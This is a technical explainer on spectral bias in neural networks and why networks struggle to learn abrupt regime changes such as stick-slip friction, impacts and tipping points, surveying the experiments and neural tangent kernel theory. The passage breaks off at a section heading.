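# Spectral bias in neural networks and the learning of abrupt regime changes

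## What are spectral bias and abrupt regime changes?

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit the low-frequency parts of a target before the high-frequency parts. Roughly, a network learns the broad shape of a curve first and the fine detail later, sometimes much later. Some papers call this the frequency principle. An abrupt regime change is a sudden change in the rule by which a system evolves, such as when a sliding box sticks, a foot lands, or a tyre rolls from dry asphalt onto ice. The two subjects are connected because engineers and scientists use neural networks to predict physical systems, many of which change regime abruptly. *Smoothing tautologies, hidden dynamics, and sigmoid asymptotics for piecewise smooth systems* (Jeffrey, 2015) describes many natural and engineered phenomena as mixtures of steady behaviour and sharp transitions. The steady behaviour is usually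 fairly easy to model, while the transitions are often hard to model but so brief that it is tempting to simplify them.

### Fitting a curve by gradient descent

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. It takes an input x (the position and velocity of a machine, say) and returns an output f(x), and the adjustable numbers, or parameters, fix the shape of f. Training starts from n examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct output yᵢ, and commonly scores the network by its mean squared error:

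L = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent computes the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower L. It moves each parameter slightly in its direction and repeats, usually thousands of times. The residual, which is the target minus the network's current output, is what remains to be fitted.

Because L is an average of squared errors, an error of 1 on one example in a hundred raises L as much as an error of 0.1 on all hundred. Training also has to stop at some point, so the errors left in the finished model depend on which parts of the residual shrink first.

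Frequency describes that order. Any reasonably well-behaved function on an interval is a sum of sine and cosine waves of rising frequency, each with its own amplitude. The slow waves form the overall shape, and the fast ones add edges and wiggles. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a minimal example in which a network trained on sin(x) + sin(2x) first approximates sin(x) alone and then learns the sin(2x) part. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), Xu's group and a group including Nasim Rahaman found the effect concurrently.

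Researchers usually observe that neural networks learn low frequencies first, but there are exceptions. In *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) say this order holds "in most reported cases". They trace it to certain patterns of error, each of which training shrinks at its own rate. These patterns are not always sine waves. When they trained ordinary dense networks to solve a simple differential equation, the remaining error was nearly the same size at every frequency above the lowest ones. It looked like a high-frequency failure because the true solution had so little high-frequency content that the error was large relative to it.

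Spectral bias can be useful when the right answer is smooth. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues used small networks to reconstruct correlation functions from theoretical physics, which describe how a quantity at one point relates to its values elsewhere. They supplied so few constraints that infinitely many functions would have satisfied them, yet the networks came within a few percent of the physical answer. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the bias toward smooth functions, since the right answers were smooth. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) calls the same bias a hindrance in scientific and engineering problems that depend on high-frequency detail. A jump is an extreme case because it contains waves of arbitrarily high frequency.

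### Frequency over the input, frequency over time

In spectral bias, "frequency" means how fast the output varies as the input varies. Xu and colleagues call this the response frequency and distinguish it from frequency within an image. A photograph with a sharp edge has high frequencies across its pixels, but the mapping from photograph to label has high frequencies only if a small change in a pixel can change the label a lot.

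A quantity can change quickly over time even when the law governing it is a smooth function. Consider a mass on a spring that vibrates a thousand times a second. Its displacement changes very fast, but its acceleration is proportional to its displacement, with a minus sign. A network that takes in displacement and returns acceleration therefore has to fit a straight line, which has no sharp features.

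By contrast, the ice ages unfold slowly but can be modeled by a law with a jump. *Learning Piecewise-Smooth Dynamical Systems* (Murari, Budd and colleagues, 2026) uses PP04, a climate model with three variables (global ice volume, Antarctic ice cover and atmospheric carbon dioxide) that measures time in thousands of years. The model's oceans absorb carbon dioxide gradually until a certain combination of the two ice variables reaches a critical value. A fixed extra term then switches on abruptly in the carbon dioxide equation, and the oceans release carbon dioxide. For a network that learns the law, this jump is harder to learn than the thousand-cycle vibration.

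All this depends on the network's input. Some networks take time as input and return the system's state at that time, so each network represents one trajectory. The two meanings of frequency then coincide, and the fast vibration becomes a high-frequency target. *Hybrid-time PINNs* (2026) starts from such networks and points out that a single one is continuous in time, so it cannot represent a state that jumps. *FreIE* (2025) applies the term "spectral bias" to time-series tasks, where a reader will naturally think of the frequency of the signal, but a finding about one kind of frequency does not automatically apply to the other.

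### A mass on a rough surface

A simple system with a jump in its law is a block that rests on a rough surface, with a spring attached and a periodic force that pushes it back and forth. Murari and colleagues use this dry-friction oscillator as one of their test problems. With position q and velocity p, and with the mass and the spring constant both set to 1, its equations are:

dq/dt = p

dp/dt = −q − cp + A cos(ωt) − μ sign(p)

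The term −q is the pull of the spring, −cp is a smooth drag, and A cos(ωt) is the periodic push. The last term is friction. Since sign(p) equals +1 for forward motion and −1 for backward motion, friction has a constant size μ and always opposes the motion. Murari and colleagues set c = 0.1, μ = 0.5 and A = 1. As the velocity goes from slightly negative to slightly positive, the friction force jumps from +0.5 to −0.5, while every other term changes smoothly.

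The switching surface is the set of states where the system switches from one rule to another. Here it is p = 0, which is only a line in the plane of positions and velocities. A system is piecewise-smooth if its law is smooth within regions and may jump across the boundaries between them.

The block either slips or sticks. While it slips, p is not zero and the equations determine what happens next. While it sticks, p stays at 0 because the spring and the periodic push together are too weak to overcome friction, and the equations as written break down. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (Cortés, 2009) shows the difficulty with a brick on a ramp. In experiments, a brick can slide for a while, stop, and stay stopped. But under the usual convention that sign(0) = 0, friction vanishes the moment the brick comes to rest, so gravity has to set it moving again. The equations therefore have no solution,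 in the ordinary sense, in which the brick stays at rest.

The standard fix is Aleksei Filippov's rule, which allows every weighted average of the two laws on either side of the switching surface to apply on the surface itself. If both laws push the state toward the surface, the state stays there and follows the one weighted average that keeps it on the surface. If both push in the same direction across the surface, the state crosses it.

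The spring and periodic force together push the block at rest with F = −q + A cos(ωt). The acceleration is F − μ just on the forward side of p = 0 and F + μ just on the backward side. If F = 0.2 and μ = 0.5, the two accelerations are −0.3 and +0.7, so a block that creeps in either direction slows down. A blend of 70% of the forward law and 30% of the backward law gives 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The block stays at rest, and friction supplies the −0.2 that cancels the push. If F rises to 0.6, the accelerations become +0.1 and +1.1. No blend of two positive numbers is zero, so the block slips. The block sticks as long as F stays between −μ and μ.

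(The technical term for motion along a switching surface is "sliding", which is unfortunate in this example: the block is in its sliding mode precisely when it is stuck.)

The model simplifies friction in two ways. It uses Coulomb's law, which treats the friction on a moving object as constant and equal to the greatest friction on a resting one, as *Regularization of sliding global bifurcations derived from the local fold singularity* (2014) explains. A heavy box often needs a harder push to start moving than to keep moving, and *Non-Filippov dynamics arising from the smoothing of nonsmooth systems* (2013) includes this effect by adding a breakaway force to a similar oscillator.

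Filippov's rule is also a convention, one of infinitely many that agree with the same laws on either side. In an example from Jeffrey, the laws on both sides move the state backwards along the surface at speed 1, so Filippov's blend does too. But Jeffrey derived those laws from a smooth system with a very rapid but continuous transition, and inside that transition the state moves forwards. Observations taken away from a switching surface therefore do not, by themselves, determine what happens on it. For dry friction, Filippov's rule is a reasonable default because it matches what people see, which is that a brick on a ramp stops and stays stopped if the friction coefficient exceeds the tangent of the ramp's angle.

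### Observed switches, hidden switches and tipping

In stick-slip motion, the observed state (the block's position and velocity and the phase of the periodic push) determines whether the block will stick. Impacts also depend on the observed state, but an idealised impact makes the velocity jump, whereas friction makes the acceleration jump and leaves the velocity continuous. *Hybrid-time PINNs* describes such systems using a guard, a quantity that stays positive or zero during smooth motion and triggers a reset when it reaches zero. For a bouncing ball, the guard is the height above the floor, and the reset reverses the velocity and usually reduces its magnitude. Real contacts deform slightly, so the velocity takes a short time to change, but a stiffer contact brings the impact closer to a true jump.

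In other cases the variable that switches is not one of the model's inputs. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, notes that the friction between tyre and road may vary drastically with the weather, especially where there is snow and ice, and that safe control of a vehicle depends on knowing it. On-board sensors provide little information about friction until the tyre reaches the limit of its grip, because in gentle driving a car behaves much the same on a slippery road as on a good one. Some earlier methods estimated friction from how quickly tyre force builds up with slip in gentle driving, but these estimates are noisy and do not always track changes in friction between surfaces. Ojala's method uses a recorded drive and estimates the coefficient only from moments of high slip.

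*VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how a driving scene unfolds, avoids the difficulty by giving the models the friction coefficient as an input. Its values run from 0.85 for dry asphalt to 0.50 for wet stone. By the textbook formula, a car that brakes at the limit of its grip from 20 metres per second stops in about 24 metres at 0.85 and about 41 metres at 0.50. Supplying the coefficient makes the change of road an observed switch. Without it, identical readings of speed, steering and braking can precede quite different outcomes, and the network cannot tell these cases apart however well it fits high frequencies.

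Tipping is different again, because the law need not jump. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a tipping point generically as a state in which a small change in a system's parameters can bring a significant change in its properties. The best-studied case is a slow drift of some condition, such as temperature or rainfall, past a threshold at which the system's stable state disappears. The usual picture is a ball resting in a valley that grows shallower as conditions drift. When the valley disappears, the ball rolls somewhere else.

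A one-line equation shows the mechanism:

dx/dt = h − v − x²

Here v is the drifting condition and h is its critical value. While v is below h, there is a stable state at x = √(h − v), which is 1 when h − v = 1 and 0.1 when h − v = 0.01. Once v passes h, there is no steady state and x keeps falling. But the right-hand side of the equation is a quadratic, smooth in both x and v. A network can fit it well without any high frequencies, though an error of 0.01 in the constant term still moves the tipping point by 0.01. If the network instead has to map v to the state in which the system finally settles, the function it must learn has a jump at v = h.

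Tipping can also happen without slow drift. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish three kinds of tipping. In the first, the stable state is lost. In the second, random disturbances cause the tipping. In the third, conditions change too fast for the system to keep up, even though a slower change of the same size would have been harmless. Hastings and colleagues add that ecosystems can move slowly near a tipping point, so a coral reef may already be on its way to another state while there is still time for quick action to rescue it. The data can therefore change gradually even when tipping is abrupt in the sense that matters to a forecaster, which is that the old state is no longer available.

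Spectral bias may make learned models miss abrupt changes like these, and people might not notice. For the block on its rough surface, training tends to fit the sharp part of the friction law last. That part occupies a thin strip of states around p = 0, called the switching band, and even a large error there may barely change the average error by which people usually judge the model.

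## What shows that networks learn low frequencies first?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a network to fit a sum of known sine waves and check at intervals how much of each wave its output contains. Two groups did this independently in mid-2018.

### Sums of sine waves

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a network on the sum of ten sine waves that complete 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between x = 0 and x = 1. The network had six layers of 256 ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. It trained for 80,000 steps on 200 evenly spaced samples of the sum. Every 100 steps, the researchers used a Fourier transform to measure the amplitude of each wave in the network's output, then divided it by that wave's amplitude in the target. The ratio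 is near 0 when the wave is still missing and near 1 when it has reached full strength. In the average over ten runs, the slow waves reached full strength first.

In that version all ten waves had the same amplitude. In a second version the amplitude rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Squared error grows with the square of the amplitude, so missing the fastest wave added 100 times as much error as missing the slowest. The network still learned the slow waves first. Networks therefore do not learn low frequencies first merely because those frequencies have larger amplitudes, as they do in many natural signals.

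Rahaman and colleagues also shifted all the weights of trained networks a small distance in a random direction, repeating this for 100 directions. The shifts disrupted the fast waves much more than the slow ones. They interpret this to mean that a network needs finely tuned parameters to produce high frequencies, and that such settings fill only a small part of the parameter space.

In *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) used a stepped target, made by rounding sin(x) + 2 sin(3x) + 3 sin(5x) to the nearest even number. Their network had four hidden layers of tanh units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve. At each of the target's main frequencies, they tracked the gap between the network's Fourier coefficient and the target's, as a fraction of the target's. The gaps closed in order from low to high frequency, even though the higher-frequency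 waves were larger here too. They report the same order for several other targets, for ReLU units, and for plain gradient descent and Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter.

The result depended on the size of the initial weights, however. With small random weights, the network's initial output is nearly flat. When Xu and colleagues made the initial weights about a hundred times larger, the output fluctuated wildly from the start, and they could no longer see a clear order in which the network learned frequencies. Both networks fitted the training data, but the one with large initial weights still fluctuated between the training points. People normally start from small weights, so this exception may not matter much in practice.

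The order in which a step-by-step method removes errors of different frequencies depends on the method as well as the problem. In their 2019 paper, Xu and colleagues showed this by solving Poisson's equation, a standard differential equation in physics and engineering, with both a network and the Jacobi method, which repeatedly corrects a solution on a grid. The network removed the low-frequency error first, whereas the Jacobi method started with the high-frequency error. They could also save time by training the network briefly and then passing its output to the Jacobi method, provided they switched at the right moment.

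### Networks that classify images

Computing a Fourier transform directly requires the function's values on a grid, which is infeasible when the function has many inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so even a grid with only two possible values for each number would have 2 to the power of 3,072 points.

Xu and colleagues separated the low and high frequencies in an image classification task by blurring the labels. They took a weighted average of the labels of similar training images as the low-frequency part of each image's label, and the remainder as the high-frequency part. They split the network's outputs in the same way and compared the errors in the two parts. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the low-frequency error of VGG16, a standard image network, fell much faster than the high-frequency error across a range of blur widths.

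Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the labels of handwritten digits and tracked when the network began to fit it. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, extended this idea to CIFAR-10. A normal label gives the correct class a probability of 1. They moved some of that probability to the other classes, by an amount that varied as a sine wave over the space of images. After training on the altered labels, they compared the network's predictions on held-out images with both the clean and the altered labels. A closer match to the altered labels means that the network has begun to learn the wave. The networks fitted waves of low enough frequency almost immediately but never fitted the highest-frequency ones in 250 passes through the data.

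This method requires a new training run for every frequency, and it alters the data. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore developed a second method that works on trained networks. They took two held-out images, blended one into the other in roughly 50 to 100 steps, and recorded the network's output at each step. They then took a Fourier transform along this path, which is easy to compute, to find what share of the output's variation lay above a fixed frequency.

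In these results, the output of networks trained on CIFAR-10 gained high frequencies along lines between images of different classes but lost them along lines between images of the same class. This complicates the idea that a network's function simply gains high frequencies during training. The gap between the two kinds of lines was wider in more accurate models, whether the accuracy came from longer training, more data or a better architecture. The gap also widened during training on ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, although in some models the within-class frequencies also rose, more slowly than the between-class ones.

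So these networks became steep between classes and stayed comparatively flat around the examples of each class. This is somewhat encouraging for learning regime changes, since a piecewise-smooth law also changes steeply in a narrow region and smoothly elsewhere. But an equal blend of a cat image and a truck image has no correct label, so the experiment could not show whether the network changed its answer in the right place, or as sharply as it should.

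### Exceptions and competing causes

Some networks show no spectral bias. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) compares networks that each have one hidden layer of 8,000 units but use different activation functions, the curves that units apply to their inputs. The tanh and ReLU networks learned low frequencies first, but a network with a triangular "hat" function did not. In the same paper, the bias grew stronger as shallow ReLU networks became wider, whereas Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that wider image networks were less biased. The two studies used very different networks and measures, so it is hard to say how width affects the bias in general.

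*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that shallow networks cannot learn even some simple, low-frequency functions if their units lack bias terms. (A bias term is a constant added to a unit's input and is unrelated to spectral bias.) With bias terms, the networks can learn these functions, and they learn lower frequencies first.

More recent work has found spectral bias in a wider range of settings. The review *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) notes that it also appears under quasi-Newton training, which uses estimates of the loss's curvature as well as its slope. *FreIE* reports it in linear forecasting models that have no activation functions, so activation functions cannot be the only cause. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks learn their activation functions during training.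 *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that spectral bias returns in these networks when neighbouring input values are similar, as they are in most time series.

Other factors also affect what a network learns first. Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, asked why different image networks tend to learn the same images early and the same ones late. If spectral bias sets this order, networks should learn an image sooner when its neighbours belong to the same class, because no sharp boundary has to pass nearby. Hacohen and Weinshall scored each image by the share of its nearest neighbours that belonged to its class. When they found neighbours by comparing raw pixels, the score's correlation with learning speed was 0.46 on a set of small mammals and vanished on a larger set drawn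 from ImageNet. The correlation was much stronger when they compared the network's internal representations instead, but the network has to learn those representations first.

They propose that early training depends heavily on the directions in which the images vary most, regardless of the labels. When they rescaled CIFAR-10 images so that all directions varied equally, the consistency across networks in the order of the earliest-learned images fell by about half. The neighbour score only approximates frequency, so this is weaker evidence against spectral bias than a direct measurement would be, but it is a good reason not to attribute every case of networks learning easy things first to frequency.

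*The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (Heinlein and Taraz, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test on physical systems. A deep operator network takes in the starting state of a system and returns its state at a later time. Its output is a weighted sum of basic shapes, with one part of the network supplying the shapes and another supplying their coefficients. Heinlein and Taraz replaced the learned shapes with fixed ones, computed from the training data and ranked by importance. Each coefficient then had a known correct value for every training example, so they could measure its error separately and compare that error with how fast the correct value changed with the starting state.

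They first made artificial data with frequencies they chose. When all the shapes were almost equally important, the low-frequency coefficients had smaller errors, whether they belonged to the first shapes or the last. When some shapes were far more important than others, the network learned the important high-frequency coefficients slowly but did eventually learn them. This fits the results Rahaman and colleagues got with unequal sine waves. A network may still learn a large high-frequency component late, but the component's size helps determine whether the network learns it by the end of training.

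Heinlein and Taraz then tested real equations, including the KdV equation, which describes waves in shallow water, and Burgers' equation, a simple model of how waves steepen into shocks. For both, coefficients with higher estimated frequencies had larger errors. However, these coefficients also tended to belong to the less important shapes, which count for less in the training loss, so frequency may explain only part of the pattern.

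For the advection-diffusion equation, which describes a substance that drifts and spreads, spectral bias did not explain the errors. The coefficients had nearly the same estimated frequencies and about the same error on new examples. The network had overfitted, doing much better on its training examples than on new ones. Heinlein and Taraz suggest that the data may have been simple enough to memorise, since 20 shapes were enough to reproduce them exactly, but they have not confirmed this. They also caution that their frequency estimates are rough. Spectral bias predicts unequal errors only where frequencies are unequal, so this case is not quite a counterexample. But it suggests that a model of a physical system can be wrong for reasons unrelated to frequency.

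### Transformers and state-space models

Transformers are the architecture behind most current language models. Many theoretical studies of them use strings of bits as inputs and measure sensitivity, the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete analogue of smoothness. Parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, is an extreme case because flipping any bit changes the answer. Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary tanh network on parity using 200 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, and found that it did not generalise to the rest.

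Transformers have similar trouble with highly sensitive functions. According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), a transformer that fits such a function must sit in a very steep minimum of the training loss, where small changes to the parameters spoil the fit. High frequencies were similarly fragile in the experiments by Rahaman and colleagues. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers with random weights are biased toward low sensitivity and finds that the bias persists after training. However, in experiments transformers learned FIRST, a function that returns the first bit of the string, at practical input lengths, although the theory predicts that they should be effectively unable to learn it.

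These results are only indirect evidence for spectral bias. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) distinguishes a general bias toward simple functions from spectral bias, which concerns the order of learning during training, though it cites a 2024 study in which models similar to BERT, an early language transformer, learned simple functions first. But a preference for insensitive functions on bit strings does not show how accurately a transformer would fit a friction law.

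State-space models process a sequence by updating an internal state at each step. In *Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models* (2024), a model given a mixture of slow, medium and fast waves estimated the magnitudes of the slow waves much better than those of the faster ones. Training the matrix that governs the internal state did not remove this bias. *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models* (2025) traces the bias to the usual starting values of the parameters, which tend to concentrate the model's response at low frequencies. These findings concern frequency over time, so they are not direct evidence about jumps in a law of motion.

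### Targets with jumps

Most targets in these experiments were smooth functions or class labels. Both founding studies also included a target that jumps, but neither measured how well the network reproduced the jump.

Xu and colleagues rounded their sum of sine waves into steps but tracked the error only at the main frequency peaks, which come mostly from the original smooth sum. The steps add many smaller components at higher frequencies, so a network could match the main peaks while smoothing the corners of every step.

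Rahaman and colleagues turned a sine wave into a two-valued signal by recording only whether it was above or below a threshold. They placed the data points along a flower-shaped curve in the plane and trained a network to classify them. Accuracy improved when the flower had more petals, because the network could then separate the points with a lower-frequency function of their positions. The difficulty of learning a jump therefore depends partly on how the inputs represent it. But accuracy only measures whether each point is classified correctly, so a network whose output changes gradually can score as well as one whose output changes abruptly, as long as it crosses the decision threshold in the right place.

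That difference matters for the block on a rough surface. A network that replaces the jump in friction with a slope gets the force wrong throughout the slope, even if it always gets the sign right. Detecting this requires measuring the force error inside the switching band, and none of these experiments included a comparable measurement.

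## Why are low frequencies learned first?

A training step that corrects a network's output on one example also changes its output on similar inputs. A low-frequency error mostly has the same sign on neighbouring examples, so correcting one helps correct the others. A high-frequency error changes sign between neighbours, so the corrections partly cancel and training takes longer to remove it. For very wide networks, researchers have expressed this idea as an equation that gives a learning speed for each frequency.

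### How errors shrink

Write eᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) for the residual on example i. Let gᵢ be the gradient of f(xᵢ), which is the list of numbers that tells how much the output on example i rises when each parameter rises slightly. Gradient descent with very small steps moves the parameters θ according to

dθ/dt = (2/n) Σⱼ eⱼ gⱼ

Each example pulls the parameters in its own direction gⱼ, with a strength proportional to its residual. The output on example i then changes at the rate gᵢ · dθ/dt, so its residual obeys

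deᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ eⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = (2/n) gᵢ · gⱼ

or, for all the examples together, de/dt = −Ke. The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel, up to the factor 2/n, which many authors leave out. Its entry Kᵢⱼ is large when a step that raises the output on example j also raises it on example i.

The equation holds for a network of any width, but it is hard to solve because K changes as the parameters move. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in 2018 that K stays at its initial value if the network is infinitely wide and its weights are suitably scaled. Each parameter then barely moves, but together these small movements can change the output a great deal.

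Suppose there are only two examples, with similar inputs, and K has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. If both residuals are 1, each shrinks at the rate 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If one is 1 and the other is −1, each shrinks at the rate 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so training removes the shared error 19 times as fast as the opposed one.

The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the eigendirections of this K, and 1.9 and 0.1 are their eigenvalues. With n examples there are n eigendirections, and every residual is a sum of them. The part of the residual along an eigendirection with eigenvalue λ shrinks as

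a(t) = a(0) exp(−λt)

whatever happens to the other parts. It takes a time of about 3/λ to fall to 5% of its initial size, so an eigenvalue 100 times smaller means a wait 100 times longer.

### Sine waves on a circle

To connect eigendirections with frequencies, Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, works through the case of inputs that lie evenly around a circle. The random initial weights favour no direction, so in a very wide network K depends only on the angle u between two inputs. Call this function κ(u). Multiplying a residual by K then amounts to replacing its value at each point with a weighted average over the circle, using the same weights around every point. If the residual is a sine wave, the average is a sine wave of the same frequency, only lower. Every sine wave is therefore an eigendirection, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which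 the averaging lowers it:

λₖ = (1/2π) ∫ κ(u) cos(ku) du

where k is the number of cycles around the circle. A slow wave survives the averaging fairly well because nearby points have similar values. For a fast wave, the average takes in many crests and troughs, which nearly cancel.

The exact rates depend on the shape of κ. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* derives it for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and bias terms, in which training changes only the hidden layer:

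κ(u) = (1 + cos u)(π − |u|) / 4π

This function peaks at u = 0, where it has a sharp corner, and falls to zero on the opposite side of the circle. Its integral gives the following eigenvalues, up to a common factor:

- 1/8 + 1/π² for k = 1
- 1/(π²k²) for odd k from 3 upwards
- (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k from 2 upwards

For large k these all fall as 1/k², so the learning time grows as k². The table compares the exact formula with the k² rule.

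| Frequency k | Learning time relative to k = 1 | Time by the k² rule | Share of the wave still missing when k = 1 is down to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 217 | 100 | 98.6% |
| 100 | about 22,300 | 10,000 | 99.99% |

The rule underestimates the gap between k = 1 and the rest because the cosine in κ gives the k = 1 wave an extra boost. From k = 10 to k = 100, the formula gives a factor of 103, close to the rule.

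The same paper tested the rule by training networks on one wave at a time until the error fell to 5% of its original value. The training time grew as k to the power 1.94 in both the shallow network with bias terms and a network with five hidden layers, and as k to the power 2.11 in a ten-layer residual network, whose layers add corrections to their inputs. These results agree well with the rule, especially since the theorem behind it requires a number of hidden units that grows with the seventh power of the number of examples. For the 1,001 examples in the shallow test, that is more than 10²¹ units before other factors, but the network had 4,000.

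The formula is less reliable for predicting how long each frequency takes to learn. In another example from the paper, a network fitted the slower of two waves (k = 4) after 50 passes through the data, but needed about 22,000 passes, roughly 440 times as many, to fit the whole target, including the wave with k = 14. The formula gives a ratio of about 15 for these two frequencies.

Learning time rises faster with frequency when the network has more inputs. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d-dimensional space, learning time grows roughly as k to the power d. On an ordinary sphere, where d = 3, the measured powers were 2.87 for a shallow network with bias terms and 3.13 for a deep one. The rule may not apply to a robot with dozens of joint angles and velocities, because robots do not visit their possible states evenly. If it did apply, high frequencies would be practically unlearnable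 for such a robot.

### Sparse data and smooth units

Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to unevenly distributed data in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*. Where examples are sparse, each point receives fewer corrections from its neighbours. They proved that the time to learn a wave of frequency k on the circle is at most of order k²/p, ignoring logarithmic factors, where p is the density of examples in the sparsest region. The eigendirections also oscillate faster where data are dense, with a local frequency proportional to the square root of the density.

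Basri and colleagues checked this with three regions whose densities were in the ratio 1:2:4. The network learned 1.96 and 3.89 times faster in the two denser regions, almost exactly as predicted. The effect was weaker on an ordinary sphere, where a fourfold difference in density changed the learning time by a factor of only 2.99. They suspect that experiments on the sphere are more sensitive to the particular sample of points.

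Under the k²/p rule, cutting the data to a quarter increases learning time as much as doubling the frequency does. Brief events are therefore slow to learn. A recording of a walking robot, for example, contains few samples from the instants when a foot lands, so a network trained on it must fit a sharp feature with little data.

Uneven data also makes it harder to choose when to stop training. In one example from Basri and colleagues, the network took 40 passes to fit the slow part of the target in the sparse half of the circle. By then it had fitted most of the fast part in the dense half. If the fast part had been noise, no single stopping time would have suited both halves.

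The activation function also matters because it determines how smooth κ is. A corner in κ has more high-frequency content than a rounded peak, so it gives larger eigenvalues at high frequencies. *Why Shallow Networks Struggle to Approximate and Learn High Frequencies* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analyses networks with fixed hidden weights and adjustable output weights. With one input and ReLU units, the eigenvalues fall as 1/k⁴. With squared ReLUs, which have no corner, they fall as 1/k⁶, and each further power of the ReLU adds 2 to the exponent.

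With ReLUs, the eigenvalues fall as 1/k² on the circle, where the hidden weights learn, and as 1/k⁴ here, where only the output weights do. The gradient for an output weight is the output of a ReLU, which bends at one point. The gradient for a hidden weight involves the slope of the ReLU, which jumps from 0 to 1 at that point. This rougher gradient produces a rougher kernel, whose eigenvalues fall more slowly. Increasing the frequency tenfold therefore divides the eigenvalue by about 100 if the hidden weights can learn and by about 10,000 if only the output weights can. Tanh is smooth, so by the same reasoning the eigenvalues for tanh units should fall faster than any fixed power of k, as long as their weights stay moderate.

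Very small eigenvalues can limit accuracy even when training time is unlimited. Zhang and colleagues fitted arctan(25x), a steep S-shaped curve similar to a slightly blurred jump, by solving directly for the best output weights. They compared 1,000 ReLUs with narrow triangular "hat" functions that can form exactly the same curves. Both had a mean squared error of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision. In single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, the error with hats stayed the same, but the error with ReLUs rose about a millionfold, to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Rounding errors had made the ReLU solution inaccurate in the directions with small eigenvalues. The single-precision error was no lower with 1,000 ReLUs than with 100.

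ReLUs overlap a great deal, so their outputs are highly correlated, whereas narrow hat functions overlap only with their neighbours. This difference probably helps explain why the network with a hat activation function showed no spectral bias in the earlier comparison of activation functions.

### When the kernel changes during training

Real networks have finite width, and for deep networks the proof by Basri and colleagues requires a width that grows with the 24th power of the number of examples, which is far too large to use in practice. Rahaman and colleagues derived a bound without assuming infinite width. For a target with a single frequency k, training changes the residual at that frequency at a rate of at most order 1/k. But this is only an upper limit, and *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* points out that the method of Rahaman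 and colleagues assumes the network's output is zero outside a bounded region.

Kalvankar studied how finite width changes the kernel on the circle. At the start of training, the kernel of a network with m hidden units differs from the infinite-width kernel by an amount of order 1/√m. This difference matters more at high frequencies because the eigenvalues there are smaller, so the same difference is larger relative to them.

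Kalvankar then compared ordinary training, in which the kernel changes, with training that kept the kernel at its initial value. With 128 or 256 hidden units, the changing kernel reached a lower final error. At 512 the advantage was smaller, and at 1,024 the frozen kernel had the lower error. The changing kernel helped the narrow networks mainly by strengthening the lowest frequencies, which they already learned fastest. So in these experiments, letting the kernel change reinforced spectral bias. The networks had a single hidden layer and the targets were sums of a few sine waves, so the result may not carry over to deeper networks or to jumps.

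A changing kernel also allows feature learning, in which the hidden units adapt to the target. This could help greatly with a jump, because two ReLUs with corners close together and large opposite weights produce a steep ramp. A network can therefore approximate a jump with very few units if their corners are in the right place. When Zhang and colleagues placed more of their 1,000 corners by hand where arctan(25x) is steep, the single-precision error fell from 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

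They doubt that gradient descent will often find such an arrangement, because a network with random initial weights cannot capture the fine detail that would guide its units to the right place. That seems plausible when the target has fine detail everywhere, but it is less clear for a single large jump, which also has a strong low-frequency component that could move units to roughly the right region. The fixed-kernel theory cannot settle the question because it leaves out feature learning.

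The need for a stable step size also limits how quickly the network can learn high frequencies. With a step size η, each step multiplies the error along an eigendirection by 1 − ηλ. If η exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue and the kernel stays fixed, the error in the fastest direction grows without limit. In a real network, the kernel may change before that happens and training may recover, but the equation no longer describes it. In the circle example, the largest eigenvalue belongs to the constant part of the residual and is about 35,000 times the eigenvalue for k = 100, so even at the largest stable step size, the k = 100 wave needs about 52,000 steps to fall to 5%.

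Most people train with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. This changes K and might speed up the slow directions.

### A flat error floor

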